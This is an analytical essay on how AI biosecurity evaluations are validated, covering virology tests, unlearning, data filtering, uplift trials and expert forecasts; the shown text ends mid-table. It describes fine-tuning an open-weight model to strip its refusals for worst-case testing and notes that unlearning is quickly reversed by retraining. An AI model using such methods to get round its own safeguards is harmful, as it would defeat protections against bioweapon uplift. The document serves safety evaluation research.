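Suppose researchers give the same virology test to the same models in two possible worlds. In the first, many would-be attackers can get materials and a laboratory but fail because they cannot work out why their experiments go wrong. In the second, suppliers or the police stop nearly all of them before they get that far. In both worlds, experts approve the questions, the scores agree with other hazard tests after allowing for general ability, and each question separates strong models from weak ones. The models give the same answers, so the correlations and item curves are also the same. But better troubleshooting advice would lead to many more attacks in the first world and hardly any more in the second.

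Only the review of content could in principle distinguish the worlds, because reviewers consider what stops attackers. But they would already have to know what that is, since they cannot learn it from the test questions or the models' answers. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the end-to-end risk is "really hard to test", so researchers rely on "snapshots" of how a bad actor could use AI. She adds that even assessing whether a model might motivate someone to cause harm is hard.

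Laboratory trials could show whether novices troubleshoot better with a model's help, which would be valuable if real attempts fail for lack of troubleshooting skill. But the trials would give the same result if attempts fail for lack of a laboratory or materials, because the organisers supply both. Researchers would need evidence about how real attempts fail to tell which is the case.

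## Comparing groups and models known to differ

Known-groups validation checks whether a test separates two groups known from other evidence to differ in the skill it measures. An evaluator gives both groups the test and sees whether the more skilled group scores higher. Cronbach and Meehl describe a questionnaire on attitudes to the church that was given to church members and to people who did not attend. Similar answers from the two groups would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire. On a biological hazard test, trained virologists should outscore people with no training, and a model should score lower after losing its knowledge of dangerous biology.

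### How virologists built the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the group wrote the Virology Capabilities Test. It recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate research and an average of just under six. Of these, 68 contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions in a double-blind process. SecureBio then tried the questions on non-experts with web search and dropped the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. The test leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

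To get an expert baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their declared specialities. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), they had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. In April 2026, SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, higher than every expert tested. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54%.

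A comparison between people also needs novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) mainly studied novices with AI help, but they also gave the questions to novices who had only the internet. Those novices scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. On a related test about particular human pathogens, the scores were 10.4% and 31.0%. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts only 15 to 30, so extra time does not explain the experts' higher scores.

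The test clearly separates the two groups, partly because SecureBio dropped the questions that non-experts could answer. That was sensible for a test of scarce knowledge, but it made a low novice score almost certain, so the score is weak evidence that the test is valid. The groups also differ in much besides virology. The novices were ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, while the experts had spent years reading scientific papers. Biology students would be a more demanding and more relevant comparison group, because Anthropic's threshold for stricter protections concerns people with a basic scientific education.

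### What it means to beat an expert

It seems odd that experts fail nearly four questions in five in their own field. Much of the explanation may lie in the scoring. According to Zhang and colleagues, each question in the version that the experts took lists between four and ten statements, and the task is to identify all the correct ones. Suppose someone judges each of $n$ statements correctly with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The chance $P$ of getting the whole question right is then

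$P = p^n$, so $p = P^{1/n}$

The table works this out on the assumption that every question has five statements.

| Who answers | Questions right | Statements right, if each question has five |
|---|---|---|
| Someone flipping coins | 3% | 50% |
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 55% |
| Virologists | 22.1% | 74% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 88% |

On these assumptions, the virologists were right about three statements in four, and the novices did little better than chance. The best model in the table leads the virologists by 14 points instead of 32. These figures are rough, because real questions vary in length and the statements within one question are probably related, but a model that scores twice as high as the experts does not necessarily know twice as much.

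An answer counts as correct here if it matches the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio infers that individual experts were worse than expected at matching that consensus, and that models were surprisingly good at it because they had learned from the writing of many specialists. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and began to doubt how far experts can serve as the standard on those questions.

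The experts could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. SecureBio describes doctoral students taking a failed experiment to several colleagues, and a virologist in a laboratory can also run the experiment again. The 22.1% baseline is therefore the score of a virologist working alone, with one attempt and at most half an hour. A model that beats it has not matched a working laboratory, but a lone expert may be the right comparison for an attacker who has nobody to ask.

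AI Frontiers uses the baseline to argue that some AI companies were setting their danger thresholds so high that a real virologist would fall below them, even though virologists have enough skill to cause serious harm. This is a good use of known groups, because if a test measures dangerous skill, a threshold that classes trained virologists as harmless is too high. AI Frontiers is less convincing when it says that public models raise the risk "by orders of magnitude". It reasons that virology skills were once limited to a few hundred people from top programmes and might now be available to hundreds of millions, but this treats access to good advice as if it were the skill itself.

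### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Researchers can remove a piece of knowledge from a model and test the same model again, which they cannot do with a person. They can do this through unlearning, which is further training that makes an already trained model lose chosen knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WMDP test partly to measure how well unlearning works. The test had 4,157 multiple-choice questions, which academics and consultants wrote from threat models. At least two experts checked each question, and the team removed anything sensitive.

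Li and colleagues recorded how a model's internal activity differs between a prompt that calls it a novice at, for example, bioterrorism and a prompt that calls it an expert. They then trained the model so that hazardous text pushed its activity in the novice direction, while Wikipedia text left it unchanged. On the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, the score of the small model Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and that of the larger Yi-34B from 76.3% to 30.9%. Their scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 and 3.9 points.

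WMDP therefore passes the check, but the training changed more than the target knowledge. The models also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. When Li and colleagues used an automated attack to try to extract answers from the altered Yi-34B, the model produced gibberish. A person who doesn't know the answer can still write a sensible sentence, so the method may have disrupted the model's handling of the whole subject. The biology text used for unlearning came from papers that the test's writers had also used for their questions, so scores on those questions were likely to fall.

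Li and colleagues had a better check in 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The result is good evidence that the public questions represent the withheld ones, but it is little evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because both sets were written through the same process. Li and colleagues also warn that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine facts into the steps that a weapon requires.

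The multiple-choice format also lets a model score above chance without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. AI Frontiers gives the human expert baseline on WMDP as 60%. If that figure holds for the biology questions, always choosing the longest answer closes three-fifths of the gap between random guessing (25%) and the expert score. Researchers still rely on WMDP to compare unlearning methods, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses the same Zephyr model.

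### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues created a cleaner contrast by training models from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text. For the others, they first filtered out every document containing at least two blocklisted terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. All the models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained on the same amount of text.

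To fix the test, the researchers also discarded every biology question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the original 1,273. In a separate version, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself, without showing the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no clear loss.

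Further training restored little of the filtered models' missing knowledge, even with about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. But when models had instead received a treatment similar to unlearning, training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid it, which suggests that these models had kept the knowledge. A filtered model is therefore a much better stand-in for an unskilled person than an unlearned model is.

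Filtering still changes more than hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and a document with two suspicious terms might be about vaccines or hospital hygiene. They drew up the blocklist from papers that accompany WMDP, so the filter, like the unlearning, targeted the test's own subject matter. Their models were also weak. Even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the biology questions, so the difference between filtered and unfiltered versions of a leading 2026 model might not be the same.

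The filtered models did well when the answer was in front of them. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the models could answer them with the summary supplied. A low score without such material shows that a model has not memorised the facts, but it could still explain a paper that a user had found. (O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can search for the material might need the model less.)

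### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

OpenAI has tried the opposite change. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b further on biology, as an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing could do after downloading it. They wanted to estimate the worst that could follow from releasing the model. The work also serves as a known-groups check, because the model should score higher after extra training in biology.

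It did on many of the tests. The model's average score on four of SecureBio's tests was similar to o3's and about three to five points above that of DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with web browsing. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although Wallace and colleagues had made training data for that task. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability, the level at which it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

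This contrast supports the tests' validity least of the three, because the training changed several things at once. It removed the model's refusals, gave it practice at web browsing, and trained it on public biology tests, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and part of LAB-Bench. On one test with written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to reply, and after training it beat the expert baseline. Much of that rise must come from willingness to answer rather than knowledge. Wallace and colleagues also made a version with only the refusals removed. Comparing it with the fully trained version controls for refusals, but can't separate the effect of biology knowledge from that of browsing and exam practice. They didn't give the rival open-weight models this training, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do.

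The study also compares gpt-oss with o4-mini. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but not before training o4-mini. Once refusals no longer affected the scores, the two models scored similarly in biology and in general subjects. The remaining data may already have contained the knowledge, or the tests may have missed a real loss. Deciding between these explanations would require other evidence of gpt-oss's biology knowledge. Such evidence is harder to find for models than for people, because a career in virology is independent evidence of a person's skill, while the only evidence that a model has lost knowledge is usually another test.

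Researchers could improve all three contrasts by applying the same treatment to a harmless subject:

| Change to the model | What else it alters | A control that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | Neighbouring harmless knowledge; possibly coherent writing on the subject | Unlearn an unrelated subject, and see whether hazard scores fall |
| Filtering the training data | Harmless documents that share terms with hazardous ones | Remove an equal amount of other biology |
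| Further training on biology | Refusals, browsing skill and exam practice | Remove refusals and give the same practice in, say, geology |

### A vocabulary test that would pass

A test that covered only vocabulary, such as the meanings of the names of standard laboratory methods, would pass every check described so far, even though it contained no troubleshooting questions. Virologists would score far above novices. A model trained without virology papers would do badly, and one with extra training on them would do well.

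A calculation shows how misleading the comparison between people could be. Say that 100 virologists average 90% on the vocabulary test and succeed in 70% of their experiments, while 100 novices average 20% and succeed in 15%. Within each group, people who know more words are no better at the bench, and both measures have a standard deviation of 10 points. Half the gap between the groups is 35 points for vocabulary and 27.5 for success, so the correlation across all 200 people is

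$r = \dfrac{35 \times 27.5}{\sqrt{(35^2 + 10^2)(27.5^2 + 10^2)}} \approx 0.90$

Vocabulary correlates with laboratory skill because people learn both during the same years of training. Models don't train in a laboratory, so a model could know every word in the glossary and still give poor advice. An evaluator who saw only the 0.90 would mistake vocabulary for an excellent measure of laboratory skill.

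Something like this seems to have happened in practice. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote papers on biological threats to contain false information, then trained filtered models on them. This should not have raised the models' scores, since none of the information was meant to be true, but scores often rose. They suspect that training on biology-like text made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

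This objection is weaker for the Virology Capabilities Test, because every virologist knows the vocabulary, yet they average only 22.1%. Their scores must therefore depend on something more than vocabulary. Researchers could test whether this is troubleshooting skill by comparing virologists who work at the bench with computational virologists, who use the same terms but rarely handle samples. They could also check whether virologists with higher scores are more successful at getting experiments to work.

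The value of the harder comparison is easy to put in numbers. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a test measures troubleshooting or something else that virologists happen to know. A troubleshooting test would separate virologists from novices 95% of the time, and the other kind would do so 80% of the time. If the groups separate, the probability that the test measures troubleshooting rises only to

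$0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) \approx 54\%$

If the groups do not separate, the probability drops to $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20\%$. Failing the comparison is therefore strong evidence against a hazard test, but passing it adds almost no support. If tests of the other kind would separate bench virologists from computational ones only 20% of the time, passing would raise the probability to 83%. These inputs are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever the two groups differ in many ways at once.

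### The group that nobody can sample

Ideally, evaluators would compare people who carried out a biological attack with people who tried and failed, but there are far too few such cases. No model is known to have helped with a successful attack.

These studies use virologists in place of attackers, but virologists may be poor substitutes because they have a laboratory, suppliers who will sell to them, and no reason to hide. Police might stop 45 of 50 groups that each include a trained virologist and set out to make a weapon. If the other five succeeded because of secrecy or luck, they would score no higher on a virology test than the 45 that failed. A test that perfectly separates virologists from novices could therefore be useless for telling the successful groups from the failed ones.

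Groups known to differ in skill are easier to find in cyber security than in biology. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks with permission, so an evaluator could recruit people who succeed against defended systems and people who fail, and check whether the two groups score differently on a cyber test. Biology has no lawful equivalent, so the closest researchers can get is to observe who completes harmless laboratory work.

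## Trials of people working with and without AI

An uplift trial compares people who have AI with people who have only other resources, usually the internet. Researchers have run such trials on harmless laboratory work. If people with AI complete more of the work, evaluators can use the difference as a substitute criterion and check hazard tests against it.

The organisers assign participants to groups at random. If participants could choose, the most capable might all pick the AI, and their success would be wrongly attributed to the model. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and statisticians can calculate how large these are likely to be. The group without AI, or control arm, shows what people could have done anyway, which nobody can observe after a real attack. The organisers also fix the main outcome in advance so that they can't later pick the measure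 with the most striking result.

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Suppose 10% of novices finish a task without AI and 20% finish it with AI. With 20 people in each group, on average two would finish without AI and four with it, a gap that chance often produces. With 200 in each group, the averages would be 20 and 40, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

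Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a third condition in which the AI works alone. Without it, the organisers can't tell whether a person and a model solved a problem together or the person just passed on the model's answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists problems that drug trials don't have. For example, people in the control arm may secretly use a chatbot, and developers may update the model during the trial.

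### Attack plans on paper

The first trials with control groups covered only planning. In 2024, RAND had participants plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the plans. The same year, OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was significant. The models used in both trials are now obsolete.

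Anthropic has since reported larger effects among experts. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written virus-reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. Its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, a significant difference, although even the best plans were not fully viable. These trials test whether AI improves a plan, but participants do not carry out the plans. Vaccaro and colleagues also criticize developers' earlier trials for having too few participants, sometimes lacking a control group, and using methods too different to compare.

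### Novices at a screen

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest set. The people with AI could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it was available, Claude Opus 4. They did better than the people without AI on seven of the eight sets, with an average accuracy of over 17% compared with about 5%. They also beat the expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test.

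Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but the 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. If accuracy rises from 5% to 18%, the odds ratio is

$\dfrac{0.18/0.82}{0.05/0.95} \approx 4.2$

although the accuracy itself is only 3.6 times as high. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the whole effect.

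Only 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds, were in the randomised part of the study. Most of them did a single long task, while the other ten answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. Comparing each of those ten people's results with and without AI removes the effect of differences in ability between them. But with only ten people, the result generalises more reliably to other questions of the same kind than to other novices.

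The exception among the eight sets was a long virology exercise, on which people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and if AI mainly helps people find knowledge, we should expect it to add little for someone who already has the right source. The evidence is weak, though, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

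The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%. The novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where they scored 28% with AI and the best model alone scored 21%. A developer who used a model's own score to estimate how well a novice would do with it would usually have guessed too high.

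The novices also trusted wrong answers. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. A confident mistake loses a mark in an on-screen test, but acting on one in a laboratory may waste a week.

### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Massachusetts over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. All of them received four hours of training in using language models and were then randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched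 off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them a goal for each task and a stock list that included irrelevant items, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed all three. The table gives the results for each task, with percentages and odds ratios calculated from the published differences.

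| Task | Internet only | With AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.3 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.8 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.8 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.6 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close (P = 0.059). It is significant among the 128 people who met the trial's attendance rule, where 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. That comparison is less trustworthy because having AI may affect who keeps attending. People with AI also finished growing cells about six days earlier on average.

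Hong and colleagues then split the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a later step of a task has usually passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

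### What the null result rules out

Hong and colleagues found no significant effect of AI, but this does not prove that AI gave no uplift, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had planned for. They had expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 finishers. Only five people finished without AI and four with it. The researchers had also assumed that 58.5% of the people without AI would manage to assemble the DNA, but only 18% did.

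So few participants finished that the trial was likely to detect only a large effect. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, about two and a half times the internet group's rate, for the difference to be statistically significant. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

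The result is still evidence, and we can estimate its strength. Nine people finished, four of them with AI. The probability of exactly that split among nine finishers is about 25% if AI made no difference, about 11% if it doubled the odds of finishing, and about 4% if it had the effect the organisers planned for. The result therefore favours no effect over a doubling by 2.4 to 1, and over the planned effect by almost 6 to 1. Someone who initially thought no effect and a doubling were equally likely should now be about 70% confident in no effect.

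Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers who report a null result to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand. Their example of the smallest effect that matters for safety is a fivefold improvement. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold improvement for these people, models and tasks, but it can't exclude a doubling. Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on how much uplift would be dangerous, which has to come from a threat model.

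Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it makes better use of the data. Taking the two together, I think AI probably gives a modest benefit on the individual tasks.

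Modest benefits could also compound across steps. If an attack required five independent steps and AI multiplied the chance of passing each by 1.42, the overall chance would rise almost sixfold. But a step that most people already pass has little room for improvement, and the combined estimate for the three core tasks was only 1.32.

### Why the screen and the bench disagree

Both studies relied largely on the same generation of models, so differences in the models probably don't explain the gap. Refusals don't seem to explain it either, since nine in ten of Zhang and colleagues' AI users gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. A success rate of 55% cannot rise fourfold, so odds ratios give a fairer comparison. These were 4.16 on screen and between 0.8 and 1.8 for the five laboratory tasks, so a large gap remains.

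Physical skill is the obvious explanation, and some evidence supports it. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. However, more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells, a task that many experts think depends heavily on tacit knowledge.

The DNA task, on which AI users did slightly worse, was partly desk work. Participants had to choose the right pieces and materials from a list, and the models often gave them wrong ones. Participants with AI sent in their first requests sooner, but they reached correct requests at about the same rate as those without it. Bad advice therefore caused some of the failures in the lab. A better model might avoid giving such advice, and a well-chosen written test might detect it.

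Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Questions on the Virology Capabilities Test describe the problem in technical terms, whereas a novice has to notice the problem and put it into words. However, people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, though this is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think the models were less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

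If bad advice and clumsy use account for most of the gap, better models and more practised users could close it quickly, but it may close slowly if the main cause is a lack of physical skill. Hong and colleagues can't cleanly separate these explanations, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and had to pass some before they could start others. A future trial could add a group in which an experienced biologist puts the novice's questions to the model. If that group did much better, poor use of the models would be the likelier cause.

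### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, they had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

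If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a lead at least this large about 26% of the time. Biologists also helped people who got stuck. The figures for second attempts are unclear because the paper reports one additional success in the control group, which would make two, but gives the total as three. The pilot's results are consistent with both a large uplift and no uplift.

The study's observations are more useful than its counts. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could process video kept telling people to press red buttons that their equipment did not have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on how AI helps or hinders people, because participants vary too much for significance tests to make sense.

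Others want more statistical rigour, though they disagree about which error to guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which makes false alarms rarer but real effects harder to confirm. Close observation can show where a model misleads people, but a developer who wants to claim that uplift is below some limit needs quantitative evidence. A trial whose control group had the same completion rate as Hong and colleagues' would need roughly 440 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, nearly six times as many as they had.

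Choosing a different task can reduce that number. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody completes without AI. In a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', the difference would have been statistically significant if five people had finished with AI and none without it. This works only if AI enables a fair number of people to finish. If it raised the success rate on a very hard task from 0.1% to 0.2%, probably nobody in either group would finish.

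### Who and what the trials leave out

The participants were paid volunteers, and nobody knows whether attackers would do better or worse. An attacker might be more determined, work for longer than eight weeks and get help from friends, whereas Hong and colleagues' participants could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for advice. But an attacker would have to work in secret, and might be less able or less stable than these students, who attended an average of 37 of 39 sessions.

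The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to carry out a whole project. If AI helps people obtain equipment or plan a project, the trial did not measure that uplift.

Both laboratory studies covered only novices, but the written trials by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that experts may gain a good deal from AI. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists at the bench. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the Active Site trial, writes in a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, that this is harder to measure than the effect on novices because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

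The trial also tested models that were no longer the newest when the results appeared. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published six months after it ended. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them will both improve. As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. A negative result like this one may stop being true with the next release, which is less likely for a positive result because later models would presumably help at least as much.

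### Cheap tests that track the trials

Jasper Götting of SecureBio ranks the evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers, from lowest to highest: theoretical arguments, tests of models, real-world uplift trials, and actual incidents and near misses. He compares tests of models to the laboratory experiments that drug companies run before trying a drug on patients, because both are quick and informative but leave out the person.

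The ranking holds only for trials done well. Götting warns that people may read a null result as "no risk" rather than "this design can't see the risk". A trial with too few participants, too little time or the wrong kind of user can therefore be more misleading than a good written test. He considers the Active Site trial the only one so far that is large enough.

Götting estimates that a new test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a trial with adequate statistical power costs millions. Righetti reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so building a test can cost as much as running a trial. Tests have a clearer advantage after they are built, because developers can rerun them cheaply on every new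 model. Righetti replies that tests lose much of their value once models beat the experts, which often happens within months. He sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle to trials than money.

Götting proposes using a few good trials to find which cheap tests predict uplift. He calls such tests "correlates of uplift", after the immune measurements that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. Researchers would read the participants' conversations with the models, find where the models' advice helped or misled the participants, and check whether a test on the same method shows the same strengths and mistakes.

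Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formal version, in which researchers predict uplift $U$ from a model's scores $B_1, B_2, \ldots$ on several tests:

$U \approx \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \ldots + \beta_n B_n$

Each $\beta$ is the change in uplift associated with a one-point change in that score. To estimate ten of these weights, researchers would need trial results for more than ten models. They have hardly any, because participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models, so the trial gives one result for all the models combined. Scores on different tests also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which score tracks uplift.

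Götting's version can start with the data from a single trial. For instance, the models gave wrong advice on the DNA task, which suggests a written test in which a model has to choose the correct pieces and materials. If newer models pass that test and the old ones fail it, researchers could predict, before the next trial, that AI users will request the right materials sooner and that more of them will complete the task. If the requests improve but completions do not, the test tracks the quality of the advice, and something else is stopping the novices.

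## Expert forecasts and risk models built on test scores

Even with a test that predicted uplift perfectly, a developer couldn't estimate how likely an attack is without also knowing how many people would try, how many of them the police would stop, and whether a released pathogen would spread. Trials can't measure these things, so researchers have asked experts and skilled forecasters to estimate them. Some researchers have also built models that turn a test result into a yearly probability of harm.

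### What experts would infer from a virology score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey, published in 2025, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The institute invited the generalists because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The survey asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert answered 0.3%.

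The institute then asked for thirteen conditional forecasts, each estimating the risk if AI had achieved a particular result in early 2026. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times as high as without that assumption. The generalists gave similar answers.

In another scenario, AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, slightly lower than for the test score. This is odd, because a high score is only indirect evidence that people could make the virus, while this scenario assumes that they can. The difference is small and could be noise, but the experts don't seem to have distinguished much between a high score and a practical ability shared by millions of people. They may have taken either one as a sign that AI in general had become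 very powerful.

The experts expected countermeasures to remove about nine-tenths of the increase in the same influenza scenario. Their median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if governments also required the leading models to stay closed, developers protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

The institute recruited some of its experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity, whose attendees may worry more about the subject than most biologists do. However, the generalists had no such background and largely agreed with the experts.

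### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

The 1.5% figure is the annual risk forecasters would expect in 2028 if they learned that AI had reached this virology score. A high score is also a sign of fast progress in everything else that AI does, so the 1.2-percentage-point difference between 0.3% and 1.5% does not measure how much risk releasing a model with that score would add.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress will be fast and a 90% chance that it will be slow. Fast progress brings an epidemic risk of 2% a year, entirely because of new tools for designing viruses, and slow progress brings a risk of 0.1%. AI would match the virologists in 80% of the fast cases and 3% of the slow ones. Before hearing any result, the forecaster puts the risk at

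$0.1 \times 2\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\% = 0.29\%$

If AI then matches the virologists, the probability of fast progress rises to $0.08 / (0.08 + 0.027) \approx 75\%$, and the risk becomes

$0.75 \times 2\% + 0.25 \times 0.1\% \approx 1.5\%$

This forecaster's two answers nearly match the experts', even though troubleshooting advice causes none of the risk in the example. A developer who removed virology knowledge from its model would therefore lower the model's score without making anyone safer.

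The real experts presumably thought such advice is dangerous in itself, so part of the rise is probably causal, but the survey can't show how much. Researchers could better estimate the causal part by asking for the risk if a developer releases a model with this score, and the risk if the same developer withholds the same model in the same year. The forecasts about countermeasures have the same weakness, because governments that agreed to regulate DNA suppliers would probably be taking other precautions too.

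### Righetti's six parameters

A risk model avoids some of this confusion by stating which quantities AI would change. Righetti built one for a narrow threat, in which one to five people acting on their own start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His model multiplies six quantities:

$\text{deaths a year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$

$A$ is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try. $L$ is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, given how long they would persist. $O$ is the share of those who would succeed outside a laboratory trial, where they would have to get materials, avoid the police and release the virus. $R$ is the chance that such a person tries in a given year, $E$ is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does. The product of the other five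 terms, leaving out $D$, is the yearly probability of an epidemic.

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science degrees, and others. These are his values without further help from AI, along with the results of multiplying them:

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
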